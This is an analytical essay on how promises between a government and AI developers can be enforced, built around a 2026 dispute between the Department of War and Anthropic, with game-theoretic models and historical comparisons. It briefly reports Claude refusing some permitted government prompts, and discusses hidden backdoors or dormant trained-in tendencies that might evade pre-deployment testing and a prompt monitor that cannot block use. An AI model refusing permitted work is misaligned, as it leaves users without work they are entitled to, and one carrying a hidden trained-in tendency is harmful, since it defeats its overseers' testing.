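# Enforcing non-verifiable commitments between a state and a coalition of AI developers

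## The parties, their promises and what "non-verifiable" means

Governments buy advanced AI models from the private companies that train them (developers), and each side makes the other promises about the models and their use. Many of these promises are non-verifiable, meaning that if one side breaks a promise, the other cannot prove the breach to a court or any other third party, and sometimes cannot even detect it. Economists have long studied such promises in other settings. In early 2026, they became the subject of a public dispute in the United States between the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and the developer Anthropic over what the military could do with Anthropic's model, Claude.

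From March 2025, the Department used Claude Gov, a version of the model for national-security customers, on the condition that it not use the model for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no way to check whether the Department complied. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the condition was "purely contractual". Anthropic cannot see the Department's prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model after delivery. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. If an analyst on a classified network had asked Claude to assemble profiles of a million Americans, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only through a leak, if at all.

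The Department also lacked full information, because a buyer can test how a model behaves but cannot tell from its inner workings what it would do in every case. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a memorandum of 2 March 2026 that the Department would be running a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. The government later conceded in court that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other black-box model. That concession weakens the case for singling out Anthropic, but the worry remains because it applies to every developer's model.

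### The dispute in outline

In July 2025 the Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on use, and on 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The clause lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), refused on the 26th in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced a supply-chain risk designation, which excludes a supplier's products from covered government systems and contracts. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The court in California ruled on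 27 August that the measures it was reviewing were unlawful. The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was reviewing a designation under a different statute. It refused to suspend that designation on 8 April and upheld it on 25 September, according to the chronology in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Meanwhile the Department was replacing Claude, and Vincent (2026) reported on 11 September in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the move was nearly complete for classified work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.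 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court was likely to grant it.

### What each side promises

A developer wants the state to respect limits on how it uses the developer's AI. Anthropic's two restrictions are red lines, which are uses a developer says it will not permit on any terms. Other firms have drawn similar lines. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes principles that OpenAI published in July 2026. Under these principles, OpenAI's contracts with the Department rule out mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons systems and high-stakes automated decisions.

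A developer also wants to be able to refuse a demand without retaliation, which does not include losing the contract. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the Department may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms, and contests only the Department's further actions. On 24 February, Hegseth threatened much more than the loss of a contract. He said he would either cut Anthropic off from the Department, its partners and every other agency, or invoke the Defense Production Act, a statute for directing private industry in the interest of national defence, to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions.

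The state's terms can also change. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, the Oxford technology-policy scholar Brianna Rosen writes that the administration accepted Anthropic's restrictions when it awarded the contract in July 2025, then changed the rule for all contractors six months later.

The Department has reasons for not wanting to bind itself in these ways. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior administration official argued that a large grey area surrounds both red lines and that the military cannot work if it has to negotiate individual uses with a supplier. According to *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute filed a brief for the government making the constitutional argument that decisions about the conduct of war belong to officials who answer to the President and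 the public. If terms could never be revised, a government would also be bound by whatever its predecessors had signed. Rosen reports that the January memorandum put the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfectly aligned models, meaning models whose behaviour departs from what people intended.

The state first wants uninterrupted access to a developer's model. Amodei offered to keep Claude available on Anthropic's terms for as long as the Department required, and to help with the handover if it preferred another supplier. The state also wants reliability, meaning that the model should do permitted work when asked. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the general commercial version. Anthropic and its partners worked to fix the problem, but the government's lawyers brought it up repeatedly.

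The Department seems to have been troubled less by the refusals than by a question from Anthropic. The official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked someone at Palantir, the software firm through which the military used Claude, whether the model had played a part in the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela, in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic flatly denied this. Whatever happened, the fear behind the complaint does not depend on malice. The America First Policy Institute argues that a supplier that can withhold, alter or condition access creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

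The developer's remaining promises concern its internal work. It promises to make no hidden changes to the model and to do the safety work it says it does, which is the training and testing that keep a model's behaviour close to what people intended.

### Observable, verifiable, enforceable

A promise is *observable* if the other party can find out whether the promisor kept it. It is *verifiable* if a court or another third party can establish this. It is *enforceable* if somebody can make the promisor lose more from a breach than it gains. The enforcer may be a court, which needs proof and power over the loser, or the other party, which can stop buying or selling once it notices a breach, even on evidence that no judge would accept. A promise that fails in court can therefore still hold between the parties. If the other party cannot observe the breach either, both kinds of enforcement become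 difficult.

Litigation sometimes makes hidden facts observable. Anthropic saw the internal documents behind its designation only after it sued. But a party has to suspect a breach before suing over it, and on a classified network there may be nothing to arouse suspicion.

For a model that runs on the state's own classified network, the promises sort roughly as follows.

| Promise | Observable? | Verifiable? | Enforceable in court? |
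|---|---|---|---|
| State: limits on use | No, short of a leak | Rarely; the terms are also vague | Hardly |
| State: no retaliation | The harm is, the motive often not | Only if the motive left a record | Sometimes |
| State: stable terms | Yes | Yes | Weakly; the state may choose its suppliers |
| Developer: access | Yes | Yes | Largely, within the contract |
| Developer: reliability | In part, by testing | In part | For measurable terms |
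| Developer: no hidden changes | A swapped model, yes; a trained-in flaw, often not | Seldom | Seldom |
| Developer: safety work | Little of it | Little of it | Hardly |

The limits on use cannot be verified for two reasons: evidence is missing, and the terms are vague. The vagueness would remain even if Anthropic had a complete log of every prompt. As Amodei pointed out, the government can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing, and a capable model can combine them into a picture of a person's life. Nobody has fixed the number of people at which this becomes *mass* surveillance. The official's complaint about grey areas is fair, because the Department cannot be sure that it is keeping a vague promise. Nor could Anthropic prove that the Department had broken it.

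When a state retaliates against a developer, the developer can see the harm, but a third party has to establish the reason for it. Anthropic's case was unusual because the President and the Secretary announced their reasons on social media, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on those statements when it found unlawful retaliation. If the Department had quietly let the contract lapse for the same reasons, the record would have looked like an ordinary choice of supplier.

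"No hidden changes" covers both swapping a Claude model after delivery and training in a hidden tendency before delivery. A swap would be hard to hide because a delivered model is static. Anthropic cannot update it remotely and has to train a new model to replace it, and the Department and its cloud providers test each new model before use. A hidden tendency would be much harder to catch if it stayed dormant during those tests. The D.C. Circuit's majority gave weight to a fear of this general kind. Judge Gregory Katsas, quoted in the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), said the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". But the California court found nothing in the record to explain why the Department's own testing would not reveal hidden biases.

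Independent testers could serve as witnesses here, but developers' standard terms discourage them. Of the nine providers sampled in *Silent Updates* (2026), six restrict outside benchmarking. Cohere does so outright, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have clauses against building competing products that could plausibly cover it. These commercial terms do not stop the Department from running its own tests, but they reduce the number of third parties who could confirm its findings.

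A school can measure test scores far more easily than creativity, so if it ties a teacher's pay closely to scores, the teacher neglects creativity. Social Science Space uses this example to explain work by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on the economics of employment. Similarly, a state that pays developers for measurable performance but only asks them to take care in training should expect them to neglect safety work.

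### Two meanings of "verification"

The term "non-verifiable" comes from contract theory, the field of the 2016 Nobel prize in economics (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström*, 2016). A fact is non-verifiable if a court cannot establish it, even when both parties know it. For example, an employer and a worker may both know that the worker slacked off, but neither may be able to prove it to a judge. A related idea of Hart's is that contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee every contingency that might matter when writing one.

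People who work on arms control use "verification" differently, to mean detection by the other side. They treat what happens afterwards as a separate matter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers detection and self-reporting but leaves out enforcement. In one scheme in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), states add special functions to AI chips so that they can check each other's compliance. States comply because the others would otherwise retaliate, perhaps by giving up compliance themselves, and not because the chips impose a penalty. "Verified" in arms control is thus close to "observable" as defined above, and a treaty can be verifiable in that sense without a court.

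The confusion matters because a proposal can make a commitment verifiable in one sense but not the other. If a cleared Anthropic engineer inside the Department saw a breach, that would satisfy an arms controller, but it might not help a court if secrecy rules kept the engineer from testifying. Even the weaker sense is often missing today. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes current AI commitments as focused on self-verification, in which the promisor checks itself, and calls for checks by several parties where the uses are military. Governments could also be somewhat more open about their own conduct. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States write down how its agencies may use AI, with audits if anyone removes a model's built-in guarantees and a public process for changing them. That proposal is aimed at foreign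 states, though a domestic supplier would learn something from it too.

### What each side holds

The state is a large buyer, and its influence on a developer's revenue extends beyond its own spending. On 27 February, Hegseth announced that every contractor, supplier and partner of the military was barred from any commercial activity with Anthropic. According to Clearinghouse, the company gave the D.C. Circuit evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, while its contract with the state had a ceiling of $200 million.

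The state also makes the rules that an "any lawful use" clause refers to, and some of them are not statutes. Rosen observes that the directive requiring rigorous testing of lethal autonomous weapons before deployment is the Department's internal policy, so the Department can revise it without Congress, though slowly. The state also decides who may see what happens on secret networks; Anthropic's clearance for classified work took 18 months of vetting. It can also coerce developers, as when the President, in a post on 27 February, threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out.

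But developers hold models that the state finds hard to replace. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and the official who spoke to Axios admitted that competitors were "just behind" in specialised government applications. This advantage is temporary, however. The Department gave itself about six months to move to other suppliers, and Vincent reported that it was close to doing so for its classified work. Claude's lead made it harder for the Department to break with Anthropic but did not give Anthropic a veto.

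Developers also depend on scarce staff, so they can't ignore their employees' views as easily as the state can. A source told Axios of unease among Anthropic's engineers about working with the Pentagon, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities.

The employees' brief is also one of the clearer signs of a coalition, in the loose sense that developers, or people who work for them, took a common position towards the state. The firms themselves are competitors. In February 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI were each negotiating with the Department, which wanted all four to accept the same "all lawful purposes" standard. The official claimed that one of the other three had already agreed and that the other two were more flexible than Anthropic. No contract between the firms obliged any of them to hold out, and none could sue another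 for signing. They also could not easily check on each other, since OpenAI, which reached its own deal as Anthropic's collapsed, has not published the full contract.

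## Why a stronger party's promise is hard to believe

The Department's strength helped it in the negotiations but made its promises less valuable to Anthropic. A buyer that can replace its supplier, rewrite the rules and threaten prosecution has little to fear from breaking its word, and the supplier knows this before it signs. Suppose the Department would rather have Claude with the two restrictions than another model without them, and Anthropic would rather sell on those terms than not at all. Both sides prefer the deal, but it can still fail if they expect the Department to violate one of the restrictions once doing so becomes useful, which is known as a commitment problem.

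This can happen even when neither party lies or misjudges the other. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995), a study of why countries fight when both would gain from a settlement, describes parties that understand each other's motives perfectly but still cannot agree, because one of them will have a reason to renege. If no court can enforce the agreement, it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party complies because it would lose more than it gained by reneging. A simple game shows when that is possible.

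### A promise as a repeated game

Suppose a state uses a developer's model year after year and has promised not to use it for certain purposes. Each year the state keeps the promise is worth c to it. Each year it secretly breaks the promise is worth b, which is more than c because the state gets the forbidden use as well as the permitted ones. The developer discovers a breach by the end of the year with probability q, and if it does, it leaves for good. From the next year on, the state gets p a year from whatever it uses instead.

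The state cares less about later years than about this one. A benefit next year counts for δ times as much as the same benefit now, a benefit in two years counts for δ² times as much, and so on, where the discount factor δ is a number between 0 and 1. A benefit of 1 in every year from next year onwards is therefore worth δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ) today.

Now compare keeping the promise with breaking it once. Breaking it brings the state an extra b − c this year. If the developer finds out, the state gets p instead of c in every later year, and that loss is worth δ(c − p)/(1 − δ) today. Since the loss comes only with probability q, the promise holds when

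q × δ(c − p)/(1 − δ) ≥ b − c

and multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives

δq(c − p) ≥ (1 − δ)(b − c).

If breaking the promise once is not worth the risk to the state, breaking it every year until the developer notices is not worth it either, because the state faces the same choice each year.

For the Department, c is the value of having Claude do permitted work, such as sorting intelligence and writing code. The outside option p is the value of a rival's model minus what the Department would lose by switching to it. The discount factor reflects how far ahead officials look and how long they expect to need this supplier. The detection rate q was close to zero on classified networks, where Anthropic could not see the prompts, though audits or cleared staff could raise it.

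The remaining quantity, b − c, is what the state loses by observing the restrictions, and the two sides would estimate it very differently. The Department argued, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, that the law already forbids the uses that worried Anthropic. If so, b − c is small and the state gives up little by keeping its promise. But the Department also complained about having to negotiate cases in the grey area, and ignoring the restrictions would let it avoid those negotiations too. So b − c may be sizeable even for a state that doesn't want to watch its citizens or let a machine choose targets.

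In a hypothetical case where c = 10, b = 13 and δ = 0.8, the state gains 3 by breaching. A loss of 1 a year forever, starting next year, has a present value of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The detection rate needed to make the promise credible then depends on p.

| State's yearly value after the break (p) | Yearly loss (c − p) | Loss in today's value | Detection needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 12.5% |
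| 9 | 1 | 4 | 75% |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 2 | No level is enough |

If p is 4, the developer needs to detect only about one breach in eight. A state that broke its promise every year would then be caught, on average, in the eighth year, and would do no better than a state that kept its word. If a rival supplier is ready and p is 9, the developer has to detect three breaches in four. Above 9.25, the promise fails even if the developer detects every breach, because the state gains more from the breach than it loses from the break in relations that follows. Better monitoring can therefore make up for a fairly good outside option but not for an excellent one, and the outside option is excellent mainly because other developers are willing to step in.

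### Mistakes, officials and costly punishment

In this game the developer leaves only after a real breach. In practice it would have to act on leaks and hints, some of them false. Let f be the yearly chance that it wrongly accuses a state that has kept its promise, and leaves. The condition becomes

δ(q − f)(c − p) ≥ (1 − δ + δf)(b − c).

If f is 5% and p is 4, the required detection rate rises from 12.5% to 20%, because the state has less reason to behave well if good behaviour does not protect the relationship.

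A developer can hurt its own position just by asking a question. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic made what it called a routine inquiry about the Maduro raid. The inquiry led Michael, the under secretary, to wonder what would happen if the software went down or refused a task in the next fight, and he took the worry to Hegseth. He described a "whoa moment" for the Pentagon's leaders when they saw how far they depended on one supplier with no alternative. A developer that wants to know how the state is using its model is trying to raise q, and here even appearing to do so gave the state a reason to raise p.

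The game also treats the state as a single player that lasts forever, but a real state is made up of offices and officials. The office that gains from a breach may not be the one that would suffer from losing the model, and an official who expects to leave in two years has little reason to care about what happens after that. Both make a breach more likely than the state's overall interest would suggest.

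The developer also has to be willing to leave, although leaving costs it revenue and could hurt people who depend on the model. CBS News reported that in March 2026 the military was using Claude in the war on Iran. Anthropic had already offered to keep Claude available during a handover. The offer was responsible and should have reassured the Department, but in the game it raised p. The Department would have resisted a sudden withdrawal in any case. Michael told CBS News before the February deadline that no company was going to take out software the Department was using. Since Anthropic cannot switch off a copy it has delivered, leaving would mainly mean refusing to supply the next model. The state would lose little at first and more as its old copy fell behind.

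Repeated dealings do not help at all when one breach can leave the victim unable to retaliate. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers each prefer peace to a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to be neighbours, neither can rely on the threat of later retaliation, because the victim would be dead. The state's promise not to punish a developer for refusing a demand can pose nearly the same problem. Anthropic survived its designation and went to court, but a start-up whose few large customers were all military contractors might have had to close or give in before a judge considered the case.

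### When one side expects to grow stronger

So far the state has faced the same choice every year. But in January 2026 the Department openly demanded new terms rather than secretly breaking the existing ones. A party that is gaining strength often does this, and the other side may refuse a deal if it expects such demands later.

Fearon sets out the problem with two countries that divide a territory worth 1 a year. Country A is rising. It would win a war with probability w₁ this year and with a higher probability w₂ from next year on, and the winner would keep the whole territory for ever. War costs country B an amount k. Each year A demands a share, and B accepts or fights. From next year, A will demand as much as B will bear without fighting. A would like to prevent a war now, while it is weak, but the most it can do is leave B the whole territory for this one year. It cannot bind itself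 to be modest later. Comparing what B gets from fighting now with the best it can get from waiting, Fearon finds that B attacks when

δw₂ − w₁ > k(1 − δ)².

With δ = 0.8 and k = 1, the right-hand side is 0.04. If A's chance of winning is about to rise from 30% to 70%, the left-hand side is 0.26 and B fights. If the chance will rise only from 50% to 60%, the left-hand side is slightly negative and peace lasts. When B fights, it does so to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it never expects A to attack and even though a peaceful division would have left both countries better off. Fearon gives the example of Russia before 1914. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans to keep Austria and Germany from striking first, but nobody would have believed it would keep that promise once its army had grown.

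Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the same mechanism applies far beyond preventive war. It arises when parties divide some benefit over time, cannot bind themselves to future shares, and can each secure a share by force or its equivalent, at some loss. Powell's examples include coups, civil wars and politicians who shield a policy from their successors, and one reason he gives for commitment failing is that one Congress cannot bind another. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is the total benefit minus the sum of what each side could secure alone. If war destroys a tenth of everything at stake and both sides are very patient, a shift of more than about 11 percentage points in the chance of victory is enough, and a smaller shift is enough if war destroys less.

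In February 2026 the Department was the rising party. Anthropic had the only model on the Department's classified systems, but both sides could see that other models would arrive. Any promise to respect the restrictions would have had to hold in 2027, when the Department would need Anthropic much less. By this logic, a developer does better to dispute the terms while it is still hard to replace. That may describe Anthropic's position, but Amodei said he refused as a matter of conscience.

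The theory fits the Department's behaviour less well. A party that is growing stronger should want to put off the fight until it is stronger, yet the Department set a deadline before it had a substitute for Anthropic. It knew that it lacked one, since the official who spoke to Axios in mid-February said that cutting off Anthropic would require "an orderly replacement". Perhaps the Department expected Anthropic to give way. Fearon's other main explanation for war accounts for the deadline better than a commitment problem does. In that explanation, each side has private knowledge of how far it will go and a motive to exaggerate.

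The Department could also fear the opposite shift. If models keep improving and the Department uses them in more operations, the developer becomes the stronger party, and nobody can enforce its promise of continued access. On this view, demanding an "any lawful use" clause early is a sensible precaution for a state that expects to depend more on the developer later.

Some concessions shift power to the side that receives them. In 1939 Stalin asked Finland for a few tiny islands that he thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they could not trust him not to use the islands to press for more, and a war followed that both sides would have preferred to avoid. Powell explains that the danger comes from a single step that changes the balance sharply, such as handing over a mountain pass, and that concessions made in small steps need not lead to war. Anthropic's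 offer to help move the Department's work to another supplier was a large step of this kind, since the Department needed Anthropic largely because moving was difficult. The Department would take a similar step if it let Anthropic read its prompts, because the company could use what it learned about secret operations in the next negotiation. A rising party can sometimes make its promises believable by giving up part of its new strength, and bonds and hostages serve the same purpose.

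### Hold-up against the developer and against the state

Power often shifts because one side has made an investment it cannot take back. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon called the result an "obsolescing bargain". Before a foreign company builds a mine, it can insist on low taxes, because the government wants the mine. Once the company has dug the shaft, it cannot move it elsewhere, so the government can raise taxes almost to the point where the company would abandon the site. Economists call this hold-up. A company that expects this invests less or stays away, which also hurts the government.

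A developer that serves a state invests in things that other customers do not need. For Anthropic, these were a special version of Claude and a year and a half of security vetting. After these investments, a developer will accept worse terms than it would have at the outset.

In this dispute the hold-up problem was at least as serious for the state, which had built Claude into its own operations. "We were single-threaded on one vendor," Michael told a conference in May, according to Defense One (2026). He said he could not simply turn on a few other models, because fitting software into classified systems takes a lot of work. An expert quoted in Scientific American says that even installing Microsoft Office in the Pentagon takes months.

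*Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report in Military Times, gives the fullest account of what the Department stood to lose. Palantir's Maven, a system for intelligence analysis and targeting, contained many prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool, so Palantir had to find another model and rebuild parts of the software. The head of one contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff went back to querying data by hand in Excel. Others delayed, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly in the hope that the two sides would settle before the deadline. Even the order to remove Claude, dated 6 March, allowed for this dependence. It gave commanders 180 days, but CBS News reported that it allowed exemptions for critical operations where "no viable alternative exists".

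Anthropic therefore had leverage over the Department, but only briefly. On 10 September, just after the 180 days ended, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had moved months earlier, Vincent reported. By October the Department had stopped using all Anthropic products, according to a spokesperson cited in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The process took about seven months, much less than the contractor had estimated for certification alone.

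Even a hold that lasts only through the transition makes the promise easier to believe. With the invented numbers, suppose that after a break the state gets 4 in the first year, while it rebuilds its systems, and 9 in every later year. The loss is then worth 8 today, and the promise needs a detection rate of 37.5%, half of what it needs when the rival is ready from the first day.

It is harder to judge how good the replacements are. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either, though he had a strong incentive to say so. In March an IT contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often answered the same query inconsistently, but the models had changed by September. Vincent also quotes an official who reports doing in 20 minutes with Claude at home what takes four hours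 on government systems. The official blamed the government's platform, which lacks agents and access to email, so the comparison does not show that Claude is the better model. This evidence is not enough to estimate p, but p has clearly risen.

The Department means to keep p high. Michael said that relying on a single model would be a mistake even without a dispute, because the leader changes from month to month and any supplier may fall behind. It would be careless for a military to depend on one supplier, but having several ready gives a state a high p against each of them. OpenAI, Google and xAI now have less leverage over the Department than Anthropic had in February, so the Department's promises to them are less likely to be self-enforcing.

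### How the English Crown became a better borrower

States have faced this problem for centuries as borrowers. A king can keep the money he borrows, because his creditors have no army to make him repay it. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) is about how such a borrower can ever be trusted.

A king who wants future loans has some reason to repay, and medieval kings mostly did. But that reason weakens when a second lender appears. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars in similar circumstances. In the game, this corresponds to a rise in p. War also weakens the reason to repay, because a ruler whose survival is at stake stops caring about credit in ten years' time. If δ in the invented example falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the necessary detection rate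 at p = 4 rises from 12.5% to 50%, and at p = 9 no rate is enough. War also raises b, since money or a forbidden capability is worth most when the fighting is worst.

The early Stuart kings behaved as this reasoning predicts. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. When the year was up, he paid the interest but refused to repay the principal and made the lenders renew the loan. He then paid no further interest for several years. The Crown cut the rate to 8% in 1624 and did not repay the loan until 1628. After the forced loan of 1626, the Crown imprisoned some of the leading people who refused to lend and pressed others into military service abroad. Judges who ruled against the king could lose their posts.

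North and Weingast write that a ruler can become credible by building a record of responsible conduct or by accepting rules that leave no room for breaking commitments. They think the first has very seldom worked, because rulers eventually need money too badly to keep their word. England took the second course after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. The Crown could no longer change the terms of a loan without the consent of Parliament, which represented the people who had money to lend. Parliament could audit spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. New taxes paid the interest on each long-term loan. From 1694 much of the lending went through the Bank of England, which would have had to stop payment at once if the Crown had stopped paying it, so a default would have damaged the king's main source of further credit.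 William accepted these limits because they helped him finance his war with France, and because he knew Parliament had replaced James.

Government debt stood at about £1 million in 1688, or 2–3% of national income. Nine years later it was nearly £17 million, around 40% of national income, and by 1720 it was more than fifty times its 1688 level. The government paid 14% interest on its first long-term loans in the early 1690s, 6–8% by the end of that decade and 3% in the 1730s. Lenders were offering far more money at lower interest rates, which North and Weingast read as a sign of growing trust.

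Later historians have questioned both the timing and the cause. In *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790*, Sussman and Yafeh (2006) found that interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, and that Britain borrowed no more cheaply than European countries that protected property less. London's rates had been falling since long before the revolution. In *The Financial Development of London in the 17th Century Revisited*, Sussman used the accounts of the City's Corporation to show that they fell by 3.5 percentage points over the seventeenth century, mostly in step with Amsterdam's.

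Pincus and Robinson, in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, agree that 1688 was a turning point but deny that new formal rules made it one. Parliament had already overseen spending under an act of 1624 and abolished the king's special courts in 1641. The settlement of 1689 said only that parliaments should meet "frequently", a weaker requirement than that of a medieval statute calling for one every year. Yet Parliament did meet every year from 1689, because it now had more power to enforce existing rules.

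Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, traces much of that power to Parliament's new practice of granting the king most of his revenue for months or a few years at a time instead of for life. He calculates that Parliament could threaten to end about 7% of the Crown's income under James II and 69% under William and Mary, after discounting for the delay before it could do so. In response to the evidence on interest rates, Cox argues that the quantity of long-term debt is a better test of lenders' trust. Lenders who distrust a ruler mostly lend him less instead of charging him more, because a higher rate makes default more tempting. Long-term debt rose from nothing before 1693 to £29.6 million in 1715.

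Cox's reply is convincing on borrowing, although war explains part of the increase. His account is also closer to Pincus and Robinson's than the papers' titles suggest, since both rest on Parliament's practical hold over the king. A state that wrote limits on its use of AI into a directive or contract today would be copying the less important half of the English settlement. It would gain credibility only if someone it could not easily replace or overrule could withhold something from it when it broke those limits.

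Punishing the king could also hurt Parliament. Cutting off his money with troops in the field risked losing the war, so the threat was not very believable. Over time Parliament began forcing out the ministers who had given bad advice instead, which punished the people responsible without cutting off the army's pay. An AI developer can withhold its next model, which would hurt soldiers and the developer itself, but only the President, Congress or the courts can hold an official accountable for a forbidden use.

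The comparison is weakest on detection. A lender knows on the day a loan falls due whether the king has paid, so for loans q is practically 1. A developer's concern with how a state uses its model is closer to Parliament's concern with how the Crown spent its money, because spending was easy to hide. Parliament responded by stating in its tax bills what the money was for and auditing the accounts more often. Cox argues that both measures would have been wasted without the power to end the king's revenue. By the same reasoning, a right to inspect the Department's logs would be of little use to a developer that the Department could replace immediately.

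## How contract wording can concede much or nothing

The wording of a contract alone is a poor guide to how much each side has conceded, because a right matters only to the extent that its holder can use it. On 28 February 2026, the day after the Department broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced that its contract protected Anthropic's two red lines and a third. The contract also let the Department use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", the standard that Anthropic had refused. Either OpenAI had obtained something that Anthropic could not, or the red lines in its contract restricted the Department less than Anthropic's would have.

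How much a clause concedes depends on which act it makes a breach, who decides whether that act took place, who can see it, and what happens if it did. In the repeated game described earlier, the definition of a breach determines what the state gives up by complying, b − c. Visibility determines the detection rate q, and any penalty adds to what the state loses when the developer leaves. A vague definition also makes false accusations more likely, which raises f.

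One flaw can make a clause useless. If the Department promised to avoid "inappropriate" surveillance but kept the right to decide what was appropriate, a developer would have no grounds to complain even if it could read every prompt.

A substantive concession changes what a party can do or what it must give up to do it, while a formal concession changes only the wording or status of an agreement. For example, a state that agrees to use a model only on the developer's own servers has made a substantive concession, even if the contract never mentions surveillance.

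### The terms

Anthropic had conceded a good deal before the talks failed. By January 2026 its usage policy for the Department allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and during the negotiations Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions. It kept its two red lines and wanted them to apply even to lawful uses. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets with no human in the loop, so the red line on them did not cover the partly autonomous weapons now used in Ukraine.

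The Department wanted no exceptions of this kind. In a strategy memorandum dated 9 January (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave them 180 days to add the "any lawful use" clause to their contracts.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes extracts from the contract OpenAI signed. The contract gives a general permission, then sets limits on weapons and surveillance. Where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" of an autonomous weapon, the Department will not let the system direct that weapon on its own. It also will not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". The authorities are the Fourth Amendment, two intelligence statutes, an executive order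 and the Department's own directives.

On 2 March, after a public backlash, OpenAI published an addition stating that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" and that the Department understands this to rule out deliberate tracking with commercially acquired data. Axios' *Scoop* pointed out that the February text had covered only "private information", which left out location and browsing records bought from data brokers. The two sides had agreed on the new wording but had not yet signed it. In September, an OpenAI spokesman said in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) that the signed agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance, but he did not quote the clause.

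Google's April terms are less certain, because they come from a report in The Information that relied on one person familiar with the deal. As PYMNTS quotes them, the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons, which covers choosing their targets, but the sentence ends with the condition "without appropriate human oversight and control". According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, the agreement also "does not confer any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", and Google agreed to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. A separate source confirmed the "all lawful use" standard to Axios (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026), but the detail about the filters comes from The Information.

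| Terms | Which act is a breach? | Who decides? | Who can see it? | What follows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits Anthropic sought | Mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, even if lawful | Unclear; the sides fought over this | The Department | Probably an end to supply; no agreed text |
| "Any lawful use" demand | Only what the law forbids | The Department's lawyers, then perhaps a court | The Department | Whatever the law provides |
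| OpenAI, 28 February | Mostly what existing law and policy forbid | The Department; OpenAI for what its filters block | The Department, and OpenAI to the extent that its servers and staff allow | OpenAI may block the use or, by its account, terminate |
| OpenAI, 2 March addition | Also intentional domestic surveillance, including with bought data | As above | As above, except for intent | As above |
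| Google, April (as reported) | Probably nothing beyond what the law forbids | The Department | Probably only the Department | No veto; Google helps adjust the filters |

Anthropic's limits had the broadest definition of a breach but gave Anthropic no way to detect one. OpenAI accepted a narrower definition but, if its description is right, is better able to detect a breach.

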